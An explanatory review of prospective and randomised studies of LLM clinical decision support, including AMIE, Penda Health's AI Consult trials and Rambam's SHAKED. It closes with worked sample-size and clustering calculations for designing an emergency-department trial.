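Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman also worked on *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an LLM system that interviews patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss at the visit, and the clinician they were due to see received a transcript and a summary.

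AMIE asked its own questions and chose each one based on the diseases it was considering, which partly answers the objection that o1 only read what other people had found out. AMIE still couldn't examine anyone or see their medical records.

An internist watched every chat through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was in danger, if the patient became very distressed, if the conversation could cause medical harm, or if the patient asked. The internist did not have to stop any of the 100 chats, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/100), the upper 95 percent limit). The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and at that rate about 43 of them would have led to a stopped chat.

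The supervisors stepped in with remarks for three patients. They asked one about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained to another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's claim that the third patient's past operation was still to come. Because two of these remarks were about emergencies, the result of zero safety stops applies only to AMIE with a doctor on hand.

The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health. Nobody in the study had to be sent to an emergency department, so it can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency, a task on which ChatGPT Health did badly.

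### Accuracy, practicality and cost

Of the 100 patients, 98 kept their appointments. Three internists read each patient's record eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's list. AMIE had included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, among its first seven for 88 patients (90 percent). It was among the first three for 73 patients and first for 55.

AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to calculate the 90 percent figure. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so the researchers scored AMIE's list against the judgement of a clinician who may have read it before the visit. Clinicians who had read AMIE's material and answered a survey said it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57 percent of visits. If AMIE suggested sinusitis and the doctor agreed without a confirming test, its answer would count as correct even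 if the patient did not have sinusitis. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower for the 46 patients with a confirming test. Its influence on clinicians could explain the gap, but so could easier illnesses in the other group.

The study gives no corresponding percentage for the clinicians. Instead, eight internists compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those in the clinicians' notes, after software had put both into the same format. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical (P = 0.003) and better value for money (P = 0.004). The internists guessed who had written what in 84 percent of cases, and about 70 percent of those guesses were right, so the shared format only partly hid the source.

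The clinicians had a large advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's interview. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues think AMIE suggested more tests because it had less information. That is reasonable, but other LLMs also give expensive advice. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals LLMs recommended were associated with 3.2 times the cost of physicians' choices. Instructions about cost might help, as they did for MAI-DxO on simulated cases.

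### What is missing without a comparison group

Every patient in the AMIE study used AMIE. The effect of a treatment is a difference:

effect = outcome with the treatment − outcome without it

A single-arm study measures how patients do after the treatment but cannot show how they would have done without it. Suppose 85 of 100 patients had recovered within two weeks of talking to AMIE. If 85 would have recovered anyway, AMIE had no net effect. If 75 would have, it led to ten more recoveries, and if 90 would have, it led to five fewer. Many urgent complaints clear up by themselves, and one patient in the study missed the appointment because the symptoms had already gone.

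The clinicians found AMIE's material helpful for 75 percent of the 44 visits where they had read it and answered the survey. Here too, nobody tested an alternative, and a printed questionnaire might have been just as helpful. The patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but they knew that a doctor was watching, and they had been paid $25 or $50 to take part.

Google's Mike Schaekermann and Alan Karthikesalingam acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (2026) that the study can't support numerical claims about how well AMIE works compared with ordinary care. They write that larger controlled studies will follow. The study was an adequate test of whether patients would complete such an interview and whether a clinic could fit it in. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, but in 16 of 60 surveys clinicians said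 they hadn't had a chance to read the result.

### A second pair of eyes in Nairobi

The best controlled evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult software closely resembles the background check Rodman proposes for hospitals. As the officer fills in the record, it sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning the officer must read before continuing.

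*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't. Penda had randomly assigned the staff of 15 clinics to the two groups. The study covers 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups' visits add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group they came from.

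Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the error rate fell from roughly 35 to 29 percent. Those rates are high partly because the raters also counted vague or incomplete diagnoses as errors.

The main weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing findings, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference wasn't significant, and only about 39 percent of patients answered. OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the raters.

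The results also depended on how Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues for whom the tool ran without displaying its warnings. Penda then introduced coaching and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. A hospital that adopted a similar tool without these measures might see much less benefit.

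### The randomised trial with patient outcomes

A second study at Penda tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, calls it one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves results for patients.

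The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the reported events.

Treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 percent) than in the control group (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 percent). But after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08, P = 0.13).

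Both can be right, because randomising the officers did not give the AI and control groups equal numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Control group, failures | AI group, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
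| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 128 of 4,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 136 of 5,000 (2.7%) |

In the example, AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the AI group has a higher overall failure rate because most of its patients were at the clinic with sicker people. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, so the adjusted figure is the better guide. However, it is based on a total of 196 failures and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

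### Better notes, similar patients

In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). But they could copy the AI's suggestions straight into the record, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-4o's wording rather than a change in care.

The effect on patients was also weak because officers often didn't take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. About 4 percent of the warnings were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so officers shouldn't have followed all of them.

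The trial started in the same chain four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group may have just spent weeks using AI Consult. In the earlier study, the share of visits that first triggered a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they learned what triggered the warnings. If officers in the control group applied what they had learned, the tool would have looked less useful in the trial.

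Fourteen days is also a short follow-up period. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She credits AI Consult with her decision to refer the child, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the harm might have taken months to appear, and a phone call on day 14 could easily have missed it.

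The researchers found no serious adverse events caused by the tool. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, far too few to show that the two groups were equally safe. The tool cost about 4 US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and running the system, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the study, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

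It is unclear whether the trial's results apply to the emergency room in Boston. A clinical officer working alone has more to gain from a second opinion than an attending physician with colleagues nearby, and the trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says the findings still need testing in richer countries, where care is already good.

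### Members of the public on their own

The Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues was also randomised, but its participants had no clinician. It found that an LLM made people no better at choosing the right next step. Its main weakness is that nobody was ill. Participants knew only what was in their scenario, whereas a person with real chest pain can describe it when the chatbot asks a new question. Real patients may also be frightened or reluctant to pay for a visit, and the experiment couldn't measure health outcomes. According to UCSF CODEX, 16 percent of American adults ask a chatbot for health advice at least monthly, so a trial with people who are deciding whether to see a doctor would be worthwhile.

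### Emergency departments

The closest thing to a trial of the Boston study's idea took place at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. Its system, SHAKED, combines several LLMs and suggests diagnoses and treatments to emergency doctors. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that the evaluation covered 1,138 patients over four weeks. One of two parallel units had the system, and the other worked as usual.

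Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and there were no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker with SHAKED, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077). Doctors' use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the four weeks.

The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28 percent with each additional hour of a shift. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 68 percent of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 36 percent four hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which may be right, but the department could also have been busier later in the shift, or the later patients simpler. Fatigue within a shift doesn't explain the decline in use from week to week, which looks more like doctors losing interest.

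A month before the study came out, the system's developers said SHAKED had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, as reported in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). Those figures cover six months and a different measure, so the study doesn't strictly contradict them. But a comparison with earlier months can also reflect extra staff or a quiet season, and the study, which used a parallel unit for comparison, found no such savings in total time.

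*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) has a comparison group but apparently no randomisation, so the two units could have differed in their patients or staff. It was an early-stage evaluation, meant to check safety and use. According to its abstract, prospective evidence from emergency departments "remains limited". An earlier feasibility study, *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients*, had only 32 patients, all of whom received usual care.

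A much larger study at Rambam was due to finish in September 2026. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) lists a target of 20,000 emergency patients, with length of stay as the main outcome. Doctors work both with and without the system's advice. This study too is observational, and part of it uses old records. Other trials of LLM advice to doctors are registered and recruiting, but *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* notes that privacy rules, among other things, have slowed them. The randomised trials with hospital doctors described earlier all used written cases.

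Randomised trials of older kinds of AI in emergency care are a reason for modest expectations. In one trial on suspected heart attacks, the algorithms could improve diagnosis, but showing their results to clinicians did not improve patients' outcomes, the researcher Chew told Healio (2024). In a Dutch trial, doctors saw a computer's estimate of the risk of death for 644 emergency patients but not for another 659. They rarely changed their plans, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, ReachMD reports. The doctors saw the estimate only after making a preliminary plan, and a risk score alone gives them little to act on. An LLM that names a disease they hadn't considered might have more effect, but that still has to be shown.

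### How many patients a trial would need

Suppose a trial asks whether an LLM's second opinion reduces diagnostic errors in emergency departments. A US federal review in 2022 put such errors at 5.7 percent of visits. That estimate is disputed, so here it is only an assumption. If the AI lowered the rate to 4.7 percent, it would prevent one error per 100 visits. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual threshold, the standard formula is

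patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.057 and p₂ = 0.047, this is 7.84 × (0.0538 + 0.0448) / 0.0001, or about 7,700 patients per group, whereas the Boston test had 76 patients.

The number of patients the trial needs depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the AI prevents the same share of errors (about 18 percent), the trial needs about 15,100 patients per group when 3 percent of visits involve an error, and about 4,200 when 10 percent do. A hospital should therefore measure its own error rate before choosing the trial's size.

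The formula also shows why the Kenyan result was inconclusive. Agweyu and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. They would have needed about 20,000 patients per group, including their own allowance for clustering, to detect the 23 percent reduction in odds that they estimated, but they had fewer than 5,000 per group.

### Patients who share a doctor

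The figure of 7,700 holds only if patients' results are independent of one another. But a careful doctor makes fewer errors with all their patients, so 90 patients seen by one doctor provide less information than 90 patients each seen by a different doctor. If the trial randomises doctors, its sample size must be multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between results for patients of the same doctor. The design effect also reduced the effective sample size for ChatGPT Health.

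Here m is the number of patients per doctor, and ρ is how alike the results are among patients of the same doctor. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. The table applies that value to the emergency example.

| Patients per doctor | Design effect | Patients per group | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.5 | 11,600 | 129 |
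| 200 | 2.1 | 16,400 | 82 |
| 500 | 3.8 | 29,400 | 59 |

Even a tiny similarity among patients of the same doctor matters when each doctor sees many patients. Adding doctors is more efficient than adding patients, but finding 258 emergency doctors would require recruiting several hospitals.

Randomising each patient instead would avoid most of this loss, but the same doctor would then treat some patients with AI and some without. Doctors would apply what they learned from the AI to the control patients too, and the more they learned, the smaller the difference between the groups would be. If the control patients got half the benefit this way, the error rate in their group would fall to 5.2 percent, and the trial would need about 29,500 patients per group to detect the remaining half-point difference.

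### What to measure besides accuracy

Diagnostic error is hard to measure because someone has to decide what counts as an error. If two doctors each spent 20 minutes on every record in the smallest version of the trial, they would need about 10,300 hours, or five years of full-time work. They would also have to judge without knowing which patients' care involved AI, and they might be able to tell from the wording of the notes.

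Counting deaths takes much less judgement, but deaths are rare. Researchers would need about 55,000 patients per group, before any allowance for clustering, to detect a fall in deaths and hospital admissions from 0.4 to 0.3 percent, roughly the rates in the Kenyan trial. Agweyu and colleagues received a similar estimate, of more than 100,000 patients in total, and decided not to extend their trial.

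Outcomes between these extremes may be more practical. Hospitals already record the time from arrival to the first dose of blood thinner, which matters more for the hypothetical woman with the blood clot than whether "pulmonary embolism" appeared on a list. Researchers could also count patients who go home and are admitted within a few days, which would include some whose heart attacks were mistaken for heartburn. Neither measure is perfect. The count of admissions, for example, would include patients who return for unrelated reasons and miss those who go to a different hospital.

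A trial also has to measure the downsides of the AI's advice. Harrison warns that a longer list of diagnoses could lead to unnecessary tests, over-treatment and extra work. Suppose the AI prevents one error per 100 patients but leads to five more scans. Those scans could be worth doing if the error is a missed torn aorta, but not if it is a missed kidney infection that the patient would have come back with the next day. A trial therefore has to record how serious each error is as well as how many there are.

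Finally, researchers should record how often doctors open the advice and whether they change anything because of it. Without those records, if patients do no better, researchers can't tell whether the advice was bad or nobody read it. At Rambam, where use had fallen to 30 percent by the end, it would be hard to rule out that the advice went unread.
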